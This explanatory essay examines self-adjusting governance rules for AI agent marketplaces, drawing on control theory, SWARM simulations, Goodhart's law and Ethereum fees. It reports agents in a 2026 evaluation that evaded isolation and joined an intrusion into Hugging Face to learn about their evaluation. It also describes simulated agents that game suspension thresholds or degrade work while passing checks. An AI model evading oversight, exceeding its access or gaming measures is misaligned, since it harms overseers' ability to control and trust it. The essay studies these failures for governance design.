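# Governance rules that adjust themselves to the behaviour of many agents

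## What a self-adjusting rule is and why it is proposed for AI agents

Governance rules usually contain numbers, such as a tax rate, a speed limit or the share of tax returns that an authority audits. Someone chooses each number, and it stays fixed until someone changes it. Under a self-adjusting rule, a procedure makes some of those changes. The governing system measures how the people, firms or programs under the rule behave, compares the measurement with a target, and raises or lowers the number. Ethereum, a large public blockchain, sets its base fee (the minimum price of a transaction) this way for each block.

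Researchers now discuss adaptive rules for populations of AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan, act through tools such as a web browser, observe the outcome and repeat. Such agents already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers and with freight carriers, which so far are mostly represented by humans.

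### One marketplace, three levers

Suppose there is a marketplace where AI agents buy and sell small jobs, such as translating a contract or cleaning a data set, for the firms that deploy them. One operator writes the terms, and every agent pursues its own firm's advantage within them. To influence the agents, the operator takes a fee from each transaction, audits some finished jobs, and suspends agents that fail too many audits. The strength of each of these three levers depends on a parameter, a number the operator can change without rewriting the rule.

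To adjust a parameter in response to agents' behaviour, the operator needs a signal and a target. The signal is the quantity the operator measures and reacts to, and the target is the value the operator wants the signal to reach.

| Lever | Parameter | Signal | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on each transaction | Fee: 1% of the price | Share of the marketplace's computing capacity in use | 70% |
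| Audit of finished jobs | Audit rate: 10% of jobs | Share of audited jobs that the seller misreported | 2% |
| Suspension | Threshold: 3 failed audits in 30 days | Share of suspensions that an independent reviewer overturns | 5% |

What remains is an update rule, the formula or procedure that turns the latest signal into a new parameter value. A simple one for the audit rate, applied weekly, is

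$$p_{t+1} = p_t + k\,(s_t - s^*)$$

where $p_t$ is this week's audit rate, $s_t$ the share of misreported jobs that this week's audits found, $s^*$ the target, and $k$ the step size, which fixes how far the parameter moves for a given gap. Let $k$ be 0.5. Misreporting stands at 5%, three points above target, so the audit rate goes from 10% to 11.5%. Sellers now run a higher risk of detection, and some of them misreport less. Next week's audits find 4%, and the rate rises to 12.5%; then 3%, and it rises to 13%; then 2%, and it stops. The loop runs like this:

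agents' behaviour → signal → gap from target → new parameter → changed behaviour → next signal

The main attraction of the rule is that nobody had to know beforehand that a 13% audit rate would be enough. But the formula doesn't account for why misreporting rises, so the audit rate goes up even when the cause is a new kind of job that is hard to describe accurately. If no audit rate can bring misreporting down to 2%, the rate climbs until it reaches a cap or, if the rule has no cap, until the operator is auditing everything.

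### Four arrangements that people call adaptive

"Adaptive" describes very different ways of setting a number, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The simplest rule has a constant setting. Reid and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose agents share a fixed daily pool of credits for calling an outside service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that helps its own task. The pool runs out well before the next refill, so every agent stalls, including those that used few credits, and the next day's pool is the same size.

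A fixed formula responds to current conditions, but always in the same way. Reid and colleagues suggest tiered circuit breakers for shared resources, in which the platform limits the rate of requests, throttles them, or pauses the whole system as total use passes set thresholds. An agent may face a different restriction every hour under the same thresholds. A marketplace fee that rises from 1% to 2% whenever traffic passes 10,000 transactions an hour would work the same way. Like a constant setting, such a formula is a fixed rule because its parameters stay the same until someone outside the system changes them.

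A self-tuning rule changes the numbers in its own formula. Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, a review of engineering work at Lund in Sweden, mentions a self-tuning autopilot that had steered a supertanker for more than a year. A conventional autopilot can apply the rudder by a fixed formula, such as a set number of degrees of rudder for each degree off course. A self-tuning autopilot keeps estimating how the ship responds and revises the formula's coefficients. It may therefore respond differently when the same conditions recur, whereas a fixed formula would give the same answer.

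Other rules are revised by people at their discretion. In 1994 American negotiators agreed on a regulation on the by-products that disinfectants leave in drinking water. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, hold it up as a model because the parties reached an interim consensus and agreed to collect new information and then reconsider the rule. People would still decide, using that information, whether to change it.

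Real systems combine these arrangements. Even for a self-tuning regulator, as Åström points out, someone must decide in advance how many parameters the model has, where the estimates start, how often to sample and how fast to discount old data. In the marketplace, the formula adjusts the audit rate, but the operator's staff choose the 2% target and the step size and can change either at any time. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020) describes "automatic tuning" as tuning on demand, which for the marketplace would mean that staff run the formula when they see a need and otherwise leave the audit rate alone. Some designs replace the formula with a planner, a trained model that picks the new values, but someone still chooses what to train it for.

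### Where the idea comes from

An early theory of self-tuning comes from control engineering. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, took up the problem of controlling a system whose parameters are constant but unknown. Their answer joined two standard parts: a least-squares estimator, which fits a model to the record so far, and a regulator that calculates its next move as if the fitted model were true. Åström's later review works through a small case. A quantity $y$, say a ship's deviation from its course, evolves as

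$$y(t+1) + a\,y(t) = b\,u(t) + e(t+1) + c\,e(t)$$

where $u$ is the control (the rudder), $e$ is random disturbance, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers that describe the system. An engineer who knew all three would set $u(t) = \frac{a-c}{b}\,y(t)$, which leaves only the unavoidable noise $e(t)$ in the ship's course. The self-tuning version needs none of them. At each step it estimates $a$ alone, in a simplified model that takes $b$ as 1 and $c$ as 0, and uses the estimate as the multiplier of $y$.

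The simplified model is generally wrong, so the estimate of $a$ is too. But if the estimate settles at a value that keeps the system stable, that value is $(a-c)/b$, the multiplier the fully informed engineer would have picked. Åström and Wittenmark proved a general version of this result and called it somewhat surprising. In Åström's simulation, performance came very close to the best possible after 50 steps.

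The result holds only if the estimates converge, and Åström notes that a colleague, Lennart Ljung, had constructed examples in which they never do. Another limit matters more for governance. The 1973 theory assumes that the system being controlled has constant properties, whereas sellers in a marketplace change their conduct because of the audits. Self-tuning also cannot fix a control design that would fail even if every parameter were known. Using it on such a design was the most common misapplication Åström had seen. Similarly, tuning a suspension threshold will not make it work if a suspended agent can return within the hour under a new name.

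Ecologists reached a related idea by starting from the limits of their own knowledge. In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), C. S. Holling and colleagues proposed that managers of natural resources treat policies as experiments and learn from the results. Dietz and colleagues applied this idea to institutions that govern shared resources such as fisheries and forests. They argued that fixed rules tend to fail because they rely too heavily on current knowledge. Conditions change and people find ways around the rules, so the rules must evolve too. They preferred the term "adaptive governance" to "adaptive management" because it conveys how hard control is and how much of the work is reconciling people who differ in values and power.

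Dietz and colleagues' remedy is structured discussion among scientists, resource users and the interested public. This leaves revision to people's discretion, so it doesn't directly support adjusting rules by formula. They also describe an adjustment that went wrong. In the 1980s, after an earlier near-collapse, scientists' estimates wrongly suggested that the northern cod off Canada was recovering, and the government set generous catch limits to match. The scientists had calibrated their estimates on offshore landings. Inshore fishers doubted the estimates because they were catching ever smaller fish, but nobody took their doubts into account. The stock collapsed and Canada closed the fishery.

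Economics added a theory of participants who respond to the rule in their own interest, which engineers and ecologists had mostly left out. Mechanism design is the study of rules under which self-interested people with private information produce the outcome the designer wants. A textbook case is William Vickrey's sealed-bid auction of 1961, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether they win, but someone else's bid sets the price, so nobody gains by bidding below their true value. In the marketplace, by contrast, each seller's conduct this week affects the signal that sets next week's audit rate. Unlike the ship or the cod, a large seller, or a group of small ones, may find it worth behaving differently just to change that signal.

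### The argument for AI agents

The case for adaptive rules among AI agents is that rules for agents need frequent revision and people are too slow to do all of it.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the need to revise rules. The last of its seven principles for such institutions is that they must monitor behaviour and adapt their rules. Agents develop informal conventions that may reinforce or circumvent the formal rules. The paper opens with an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information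 about the evaluation.

Törnberg expects well-meant rules to cause trouble too. If a scientific journal required agents to review other agents' work before they could publish, they might write superficial reviews for the credits, or reviewers might collude. Rules that work individually may also have different effects in combination, which makes them hard to design correctly in advance. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) uses the theory of complex systems to make a similar argument about AI regulation in general. Paz argues that companies reorganise themselves around the legal risk categories, so compliance goes up while the harm moves elsewhere, and that regulators should therefore treat each policy as a hypothesis to test and revise.

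Reid and colleagues provide the stronger material on speed. Agents act so fast that a failure can spread before anyone steps in, and oversight that depends on escalation to humans becomes overloaded. Repeated interaction also favours whatever strategy extracts the most value, whether or not anyone approved it, so an organisation that tells its agents to limit their use of a shared resource soon loses out to others that do not. Tests also become outdated. A booking agent may pass its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of rivals and, six months later, face dozens competing for scarce slots. A fee or audit rate that staff calibrated at launch would become outdated in the same way.

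Someone who accepts both claims has a reason to let a formula do some of the revising, though this is an inference. Törnberg wants revision to happen under human oversight, with people keeping authority over objectives and acceptable risks, and wants experiments first that test different rules on matched populations of agents. The controls that Reid and colleagues list for overuse and instability are mainly usage limits, prices, quotas, circuit breakers and enforced delays. They concede that choosing the thresholds for limits on individual agents is "non-trivial", and a self-tuning rule is supposed to remove that difficulty.

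Some of their own examples are reasons not to rush. In one, a seller cuts its price slightly and a large population of buying agents switches to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents all switch to the next-cheapest seller, which then does the same. A marketplace fee that rises with traffic could cause the same cycle between two marketplaces. Reid and colleagues also want to keep participants from knowing what triggers the circuit breakers for shared resources, so that agents cannot game them. Such secrecy is harder to maintain for a self-tuning rule, since each change in the fee reveals a little about its formula. Törnberg leans towards openness instead. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents that Törnberg designed and runs, has a machine-readable constitution and a public log of decisions.

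### How much exists in practice

There is very little governance among AI agents. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed projects that combine agents with blockchains, and they have since extended their data to 1 September 2026. Of the 855 projects they classified, 750 had a usable description. Of those, 91 mentioned governance, and 44 did so in a sentence that also named an agent. Of these 44 projects, 23 described only voting rights that come with a token, 11 described rules that constrain agents, and 10 described agents that take part in governance. These counts rely on the projects' own descriptions, which are more likely to exaggerate a feature than to omit it.

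Shen and colleagues found adaptive governance in vendor material for several infrastructure projects but "in no deployment we could verify". They use the term for agents that analyse a community's record of participation and recommend changes to its voting rules or incentives, which is narrower than a self-tuning rule. Their finding therefore does not cover fee formulas like Ethereum's, which need no agent to recommend changes and already set fees, in real money, for populations that include many trading bots.

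## Choosing what to measure and which parameters may move

Before an operator can write an update rule, someone has to choose which signal the rule will react to and which parameters it may change. Mistakes here are serious because the rule will keep changing a parameter whether or not the changes do any good. SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems), an open-source simulator of interacting AI agents, is a useful case because its developers measured the effects of several levers one at a time.

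In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated seven scenarios, running each five times with different random seeds. Most of the agents follow scripts. Honest agents try to complete their tasks, opportunistic agents take whatever benefits them most at the moment, and adversarial agents try to do as much damage as they can. One agent proposes an interaction, another accepts or rejects it, and a governing system taxes, audits or suspends agents.

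### From four observations to one probability

The regulator in SWARM cannot see directly whether an interaction did good or harm. What it has is four observations: how far the task progressed, how much rework followed, how often a verifier rejected the result, and how engaged the other party was. A weighted sum turns these into a score $v$ between −1 and +1. By default, task progress has a weight of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each. A curve then converts the score into a probability that the interaction was beneficial:

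$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kv}}, \qquad k = 2$$

Take a translation job from the marketplace, and suppose that each observation is already on a scale from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). The translation is nearly complete (0.8), needed little rework (0.5), failed a check (−0.5) and drew a mildly positive response (0.2). Then

$$v = 0.4(0.8) + 0.2(0.5) + 0.2(-0.5) + 0.2(0.2) = 0.36$$

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.72}} \approx 0.67$$

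The remaining 0.33 is the estimated chance that the job did harm. Toxicity, SWARM's main signal, is the average of $1-p$ over all accepted interactions. The quality gap is the average $p$ of accepted interactions minus the average $p$ of rejected ones. If agents accept three jobs with $p$ of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.63 and reject two with 0.50 and 0.40, toxicity is 0.30 and the quality gap is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. A negative gap would mean agents were accepting worse work than they rejected, which economists call adverse selection.

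Probabilities keep information that a pass/fail label loses. If the pass mark were 0.5, jobs at 0.85 and 0.51 would both pass, so a regulator counting only passes would miss a market-wide fall from 0.85 to 0.51.

The formula also limits which targets make sense. With $k$ at 2, $p$ always lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Toxicity therefore cannot fall below 0.12 even if every job is flawless, and a rule with a target of 0.10 would tighten forever. (One of the paper's robustness checks lists adversarial agents with an average $p$ of 0.03, which the formula cannot produce at this setting.)

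The value $p$ also isn't a real probability until somebody checks, across many interactions with a $p$ of 0.67, that about two thirds were beneficial. Aiersilan and Savitt concede that their conversion is a "stark simplification" and still needs this kind of calibration against human judgements. One of their side experiments shows why calibration matters. Language-model agents with explicit safety instructions were scored as marginally more toxic than others because the scoring method gave their cautious language low marks for cooperation. A self-tuning rule that relied on these scores would have tightened because the agents were being careful.

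### Levers that only add cost

Aiersilan and Savitt varied one parameter at a time and held the rest constant. The table gives toxicity and welfare at the lowest and highest settings of each of four parameters. Welfare here is effectively the sum of the agents' payoffs.

| Parameter | Range tested | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of expected harm charged to each agent | 0 to 100% | 0.315 to 0.315 | 262 to −67 |
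| Transaction tax | 0 to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| Audit probability | 0 to 50% | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
| Reputation carried over each round | 70 to 100% | 0.303 to 0.292 | 108 to 118 |

The charge for harm is the clearest case. Welfare falls by about 33 for each additional tenth of the harm that is charged, while toxicity stays at 0.315 at every setting. The charge evidently changed how welfare was calculated without changing what the agents did.

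The translation job shows how welfare can go negative. In the baseline settings, the two parties together gain 2 from a beneficial interaction and lose 1 from a harmful one, so the job's expected surplus is about 1.02. A harmful interaction also does 2 units of damage to the wider system, so the expected damage is 0.65. Under the payoff formulas, each party pays separately for this damage. At 100%, the pair pays 1.31 and loses money on a job whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. At 50%, their combined payment would equal the expected harm, and total welfare is still positive, at 97. The collapse to −67 therefore comes largely from charging for the same harm twice.

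Welfare is a misleading signal for a similar reason. The *SWARM* project page reports that populations with only 20% honest agents reached 55% higher welfare than wholly honest ones. The developers call this a measurement artefact, and it disappears once each agent bears at least half the harm. Below that point, the welfare figure leaves out some of the damage, so a rule that adjusts parameters to raise welfare could favour dishonest agents.

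The transaction tax does slightly worse than no tax. None of the rates that Aiersilan and Savitt tested reaches a toxicity target of 0.29, and a rate of zero comes closest. A self-tuning rule given that target would still raise the tax at the first reading and keep raising it.

With audits, the failure would be harder to notice. If the audit rate starts at 25% and follows the marketplace's weekly formula, with its step size of 0.5, and toxicity stays about 0.01 above target, the rate rises by half a percentage point a week. After a year, the operator is auditing about half of all interactions and toxicity has not changed.

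Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that audits may already deter as much as they can at low rates, or that the penalties are too weak. The first explanation doesn't fit their figures, since toxicity is just as low with no audits. A simpler explanation, which they list among their limitations, is that the scripted agents treat taxes, audits and suspensions as accounting penalties and never change their plans because of them. The sweep therefore doesn't show whether audits would deter agents that do respond. It does show that tuning a parameter with no effect on the outcome only raises the operator's costs.

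A charge that doesn't change how any agent behaves may still change which agents stay in use. According to the project page, honest agents did 43% better than dishonest ones, across 21 configurations, when agents bore at least half the harm. If firms withdrew agents that lost money, toxicity might fall over time. A sweep that runs the same agents at every setting would miss this effect.

Aiersilan and Savitt also compared a package of strict settings with a baseline that had no tax and no suspensions. Toxicity was 0.300 in both, but welfare was 40% lower under the strict package (108.5 against 181.4). But the two scenarios also assign different payoffs to good and bad interactions, so the 40% difference can't be attributed to the strict settings alone.

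### A lever that reverses

Suspending agents can change toxicity even when no agent reacts, because it takes the suspended agents out of the market. SWARM's circuit breaker suspends an agent by freezing it when its recent toxicity exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

| Suspension threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
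| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |

Suppose a regulator starts with a threshold of 0.35 and tightens it whenever toxicity exceeds 0.29. The first reading is 0.300, so the regulator lowers the threshold, say to 0.20. Toxicity then rises to 0.335, and welfare falls from 108.5 to 38.2. The gap from the toxicity target has grown from about 0.01 to 0.045, so a rule with proportional steps now tightens more than four times as hard. To anyone watching the toxicity signal, the market seems to be deteriorating and to need tighter rules.

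If the same rule started at a threshold of 0.50, its first move, to 0.35, would cut toxicity by a tenth. It would then keep tightening past the best setting, because no threshold in the table brings toxicity down to the target of 0.29. A target of 0.31 would have stopped it at 0.35.

This sequence is an inference from separate runs, each with a constant threshold. Changing the threshold during a run might produce a different sequence, for instance if agents already suspended did not return.

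The paper's other figures suggest why the effect reverses. Honest agents have an average $p$ of 0.74, or a toxicity of about 0.26, so a threshold of 0.20 would suspend typical honest agents along with the bad ones. A threshold of 0.35 avoids suspending most honest agents, while 0.50 probably leaves too many poor performers active.

Whether 0.20 is worse depends on what the operator cares about. Toxicity is an average per accepted interaction, so if the strict threshold shrank the market enough, total harm may have fallen even as the average rose. The average can also fail to reveal a market collapse. In SWARM's adversarial scenario, toxicity was 0.308, barely above the baseline, although trade had stopped completely after an early phase of exploitation. Once trade stops, there are no accepted interactions to average, so an operator using toxicity as a signal also needs to measure activity.

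An operator can guard against both kinds of failure by testing each parameter at several fixed settings before letting a formula adjust it. The formula should control only parameters whose effect clearly exceeds the variation between runs, and only over a range where the effect keeps the same direction. In SWARM, toxicity typically varies by about 0.01 between runs of the same setting. Changing the audit rate moved toxicity by only 0.001, so the audit rate doesn't meet the first condition. The suspension threshold meets both, but only between 0.35 and 0.50. Carrying over all reputation gave the best result, so an operator could fix the carryover rate at 100%.

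That takes a lot of testing in a large system. An earlier release of SWARM had six levers and a later one has more than 27, and sweeping them one at a time would still miss the combined effects that worry Törnberg. Sometimes the right parameter isn't on the list. *SWARM* (Savitt, 2026), the software's documentation, summarises a study of 11 scenarios in which the market broke down once the share of adversarial agents reached a point somewhere between 37.5% and 50%. Tuning the governance settings delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and the critical lever was collusion detection.

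### Agents that learn the measure

Even a good signal may lose its value once a governing system acts on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The better-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this version through Keith Hoskin's rewording to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it.

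SWARM includes "threshold dancers", agents that deliberately adjust their output to keep their score just good enough to avoid suspension. Their scenario had the highest welfare of the seven, at 354.8, and a toxicity of 0.353, but none of its runs met the success criteria. A regulator that measured only welfare would have rated it the best market. It is unclear how close the agents came to the threshold, because the paper gives it as about 0.35 in the discussion and 0.80 in the list of settings. Moving the threshold would not necessarily help, since an agent that can find it once can look for it again after every change. In another SWARM script, a suspended agent does good work just long enough to restore its score, then goes back to exploiting others.

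Pass/fail checks leave even more room for an agent to lower its quality undetected. In a companion experiment, a simulated agent built up a good record, then drifted, and finally delivered degraded work over 579 interactions. It cut its costs by 98% and still passed every pass/fail check, including those on its acceptance rate and a benchmark. Four continuous measures, including the toxicity trend and the quality gap, all showed the decline.

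A real agent can do something similar without bad intent. In *Repo Optimizer*, Sen describes telling a coding agent to reduce its own running time and cost overnight. The cost of a run fell from $3–5 to $0.12, and the agent still passed all three benchmark tests. Its nine changes included switching to a much cheaper model and adding an instruction to finish as soon as the tests passed, with no extra verification. Sen regards the dropped checks as redundant, and they may have been, but passing three tests doesn't show whether the agent got worse at anything those tests leave out.

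David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal, and a designer needs different remedies for them. The mildest is the regressional kind, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates with a basketball team that picks players by height alone, although height is only imperfectly correlated with ability. Statistical correction can deal with much of this. In the extremal kind, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but stops doing so when someone pushes it far outside that range. In the causal kind, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains, changing the measure may not change the goal because neither causes the other. For example, long answers may tend to be good because people with more to say write answers that are both longer and better. Rewarding length would then make answers longer without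 improving them.

That example is from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which did not study the adversarial kind, where an agent deliberately manipulates the measure, because its models were too weak to do so. Designers can no longer assume that agents are too weak, since agents joined the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to get information about their own evaluation.

The size of the damage depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, and among the highest values of $M$, a higher $M$ goes with a lower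 $G$. A marketplace that gave its top-rated 1% of sellers a lower fee would be selecting from this region. Checking that ratings and quality go together across all sellers would not reveal the problem.

### How much of SWARM is adaptive

One of SWARM's seven scenarios is called "Adaptive Governance", but its listed settings, a 5% tax and a suspension threshold of 0.70, are constants. The software includes a module that activates governance based on forecast risk, so levers might switch on and off during a run. Switching them on by a set formula would still be a fixed rule, so the scenario is not evidence about self-tuning. The later release adds an experimental loop that changes governance parameters, runs scenarios and scores the results, which is closer to automated design than to a rule that adjusts itself in operation.

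Aiersilan and Savitt tested adaptation itself in a companion experiment in Mesa, a separate simulation framework. They combined the charge for harm with a moving acceptance threshold, which sets how good an interaction must be to go ahead. When agents bore the full harm, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137%, and the moving threshold did better than fixed ones.

This is encouraging but hard to interpret. Toxicity is measured only over accepted interactions, so a stricter acceptance threshold lowers it by definition. In the five-job example above, refusing the job at 0.63 as well would cut toxicity from 0.30 to 0.265 without any agent improving. Welfare can also rise without improvement, because under the baseline payoffs and a full charge on both parties, any job with a $p$ below about 0.71 reduces the total. Aiersilan and Savitt also report that welfare recovered when agents could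 learn to improve their work after a rejection, which would be more valuable. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of refusing bad jobs, an experimenter would have to measure the quality of everything agents propose, including rejected proposals.

### A test for a signal

An operator can assess a candidate signal by asking whether it tracks the harm, who can fake it and how easily, and how late it arrives.

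Answering the first question requires an independent measure of harm, at least for a sample. In the marketplace, experts could closely examine 200 randomly chosen jobs and compare their verdicts with the signal. They should repeat the comparison after the rule has been in use for a while because, by Goodhart's law, the signal may track harm less well once the rule relies on it.

A designer can test the weights by working out the best score a cheat could get. Suppose a SWARM agent makes no progress on the task but gets perfect marks on rework, rejections and engagement. Its $v$ is 0.6 and its $p$ is 0.77, higher than the honest average of 0.74. Raising the weight on task progress from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the cheat's $p$ to 0.60 and raises the honest average to 0.865. Weight should go on observations that are hard to produce without doing the work, though an agent may still be able to falsify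 them outright.

Delay comes partly from averaging. SWARM's circuit breaker averages an agent's toxicity over a sliding window. Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and an agent with an honest record, at 0.26, suddenly starts doing the worst possible work, at 0.88. The breaker trips after 2 bad interactions if the window is 10 interactions long, and after 8 if it is 50. Shorter windows are quicker but suspend more agents for bad luck.

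Detection in a large network can be much slower. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes a system that traces and corrects harmful norms among simulated agents. Under attack, the system took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation, and more than 177 in a quarter of cases. An operator who updated a parameter every 20 steps would typically have changed it three times before the system detected the first violation, which is a reason to keep each change small.

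Applied to the marketplace's three signals, the test gives different answers for each:

| Signal | Does it track the harm? | Who can fake it, and at what cost? | How late is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity in use | Tracks congestion but not misconduct | Anyone who sends junk jobs, for 1% of a price they set themselves | Seconds |
| Share of audited jobs that the seller misreported | Tracks only the misreporting that auditors can recognise | Sellers who learn what auditors look for; cheap if the audit is a fixed checklist | About a week |
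| Share of suspensions that a reviewer overturns | Tracks wrongful suspensions but not bad sellers who stay active | Mainly the reviewer, by applying a different standard | Weeks |

The last signal could mislead an update rule because it reflects only wrongful suspensions and misses sellers who should have been suspended. An operator that loosens the suspension threshold whenever reviewers overturn more than 5% of suspensions would also need to check the audit results before each loosening.

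## Choosing the update rule and how fast it may move

An operator who has a signal worth reacting to and a parameter that affects it must still choose a formula to connect them and decide how far the parameter may move at each update. Most formulas either move the parameter according to the gap between the signal and its target, or estimate how strongly participants respond and set the parameter to the value that should close the gap if that estimate is right.

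### Following the gap

The simplest rule sets the parameter from the latest gap alone. For the marketplace's audit rate, with $e_t = s_t - s^*$ as the gap,

$$p_{t+1} = p_0 + k_P\,e_t$$

Control engineers call this proportional control. Suppose the base rate $p_0$ is 10%, $k_P$ is 0.5, and sellers respond as in the earlier example, where misreporting was 5% at an audit rate of 10% and 4% at 11.5%. The audit rate then settles at about 11.1% and misreporting at about 4.25%. Misreporting can't reach the 2% target, because a gap of zero would return the audit rate to 10%, where misreporting is 5%. The formula always gives the same audit rate for the same gap, so it is a fixed rule.

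Written out from the first week, the marketplace's weekly formula sets the audit rate by the sum of all gaps so far:

$$p_{t+1} = p_0 + k\,(e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_t)$$

This is integral control, which stops adjusting only when the gap is zero. Many industrial controllers use both a proportional term, to react quickly, and an integral term, to remove the remaining gap.

A running sum can keep a parameter at its limit for too long. Suppose the operator caps audits at 20% but keeps adding up the gaps while misreporting stays high for three months. When misreporting drops, the audit rate stays at the cap until negative gaps cancel the surplus. Engineers call this windup and prevent it by freezing the sum while the parameter is at its limit.

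Blockchain fees follow an integral rule too. Berger, Felten and Fritsch (2026), in *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559*, describe a version with a backlog $z$ that adds up all computation above the target $T$:

$$z_{i+1} = \max(0,\; z_i + g_i - T), \qquad \text{fee}_i = \text{fee}_{\min}\; e^{\,z_i/(AT)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the computation used in round $i$, and $A$ sets the speed. If use runs at twice the target, the fee grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every $A$ rounds. The backlog can't fall below zero, so a quiet night doesn't build up credit that would delay the fee's response the next morning. Each step is a percentage of the current fee, so the same setting works whether the fee is 5 or 500.

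### Estimating the response first

The second family needs a model of how participants respond. For the audit rate, let $x_t$ be the latest change in the rate and $y_t$ the change in misreporting that followed, and assume $y_t = \theta x_t$ plus noise. With an estimate $\hat\theta_t$, the rule sets

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \frac{s_t - s^*}{\hat\theta_t}$$

Recursive least squares is the standard way to keep the estimate current without refitting the whole record each week:

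$$\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta_{t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - \hat\theta_{t-1}x_t)$$

$$K_t = \frac{P_{t-1}x_t}{\lambda + P_{t-1}x_t^2}, \qquad P_t = \frac{(1 - K_t x_t)\,P_{t-1}}{\lambda}$$

The bracket in the first line is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the old estimate implied. The gain $K_t$ sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate. The gain depends on $P$, which measures how uncertain the estimate is and shrinks as informative data arrive. The forgetting factor $\lambda$, at most 1, discounts old data by giving an observation $n$ weeks old the weight $\lambda^n$. A value of 1 weights all observations equally, while at 0.9 a ten-week-old observation counts about a third as much as a new one.

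In the audit example, the rate first rose by 1.5 points and misreporting fell by 1 point, so the first estimate of the effect is −0.67. The rule uses this estimate to calculate how far to move the rate, so nobody has to choose a step size. Misreporting is still 2 points above target, so the rule raises the audit rate by 3 points, to 14.5%. Suppose misreporting then falls by 3 points, to 1%, instead of the 2 points the estimate implied. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the gain is 0.27, the estimate moves to −0.94, and the rule lowers the audit rate to 13.4%.

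The formula still contains a step size, because dividing the gap by $\hat\theta$ is the same as multiplying it by one over the estimated response. If participants respond more than twice as strongly as estimated, each correction overshoots by more than the original gap, and the swings grow.

It is easy to misestimate how behaviour responds to a parameter, because the rule itself links the two. Anchuri and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2*, studied fees on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. A plain regression over 16.9 million observations gave an elasticity of +0.094, as if higher fees made people use the network more. Congestion raises usage and the fee together, and more data would not remove the resulting error. They then compared wallets with themselves over time and with one another in the same hour, held the number of transactions constant,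 and used only the fee variation that each wallet's previous fee predicted. This gave an elasticity of −0.036, so a planner that relied on the first figure would mistakenly cut the fee to relieve congestion.

### One step size on Ethereum

Ethereum's base fee shows what a step size can do. After each block, the network computes

$$b_{t+1} = b_t\left[1 + d\,\frac{g_t - g^*}{g^*}\right], \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

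where $b_t$ is the base fee, $g_t$ the load (the computation in the block) and $g^*$ the target, which is half of what a block can hold. A full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%.

Suppose that users' valuations, the most they would pay, are spread evenly between 200 and 220, and that demand is twice the target, so that a fee below 200 fills the block exactly. At 210, half the users are willing to pay, the load equals the target, and the fee stays where it is. For a fee in the range, the load's gap from the target, as a fraction of the target, is $(210-b)/10$. Writing $x = b - 210$ for the deviation from the resting fee,

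$$x_{t+1} = (1 - 21d)\,x_t - \frac{d\,x_t^2}{10}$$

For small deviations the squared term hardly matters, so each deviation is the previous one multiplied by $1-21d$. At $d = 1/8$ the factor is −1.625, so the fee jumps to the other side of 210 and lands farther away. At $d = 0.05$ the factor is −0.05, and the deviation almost vanishes in one block. Starting from 211, the two step sizes give:

| Block | Fee, $d=1/8$ | Block fullness | Fee, $d=0.05$ | Block fullness |
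|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 211.0 | 45% | 211.0 | 45% |
| 1 | 208.4 | 58% | 209.9 | 50% |
| 2 | 212.6 | 37% | 210.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 205.6 | 72% | 210.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 216.8 | 16% | 210.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 198.3 | 100% | 210.0 | 50% |
| 6 | 223.1 | 0% | 210.0 | 50% |
| 7 | 195.2 | 100% | 210.0 | 50% |

The swings stop growing from block 5, since a block can't be more than full or less than empty. The fee stays within about 7% of 210, even though the load on the computers that process the blocks alternates between nothing and the maximum.

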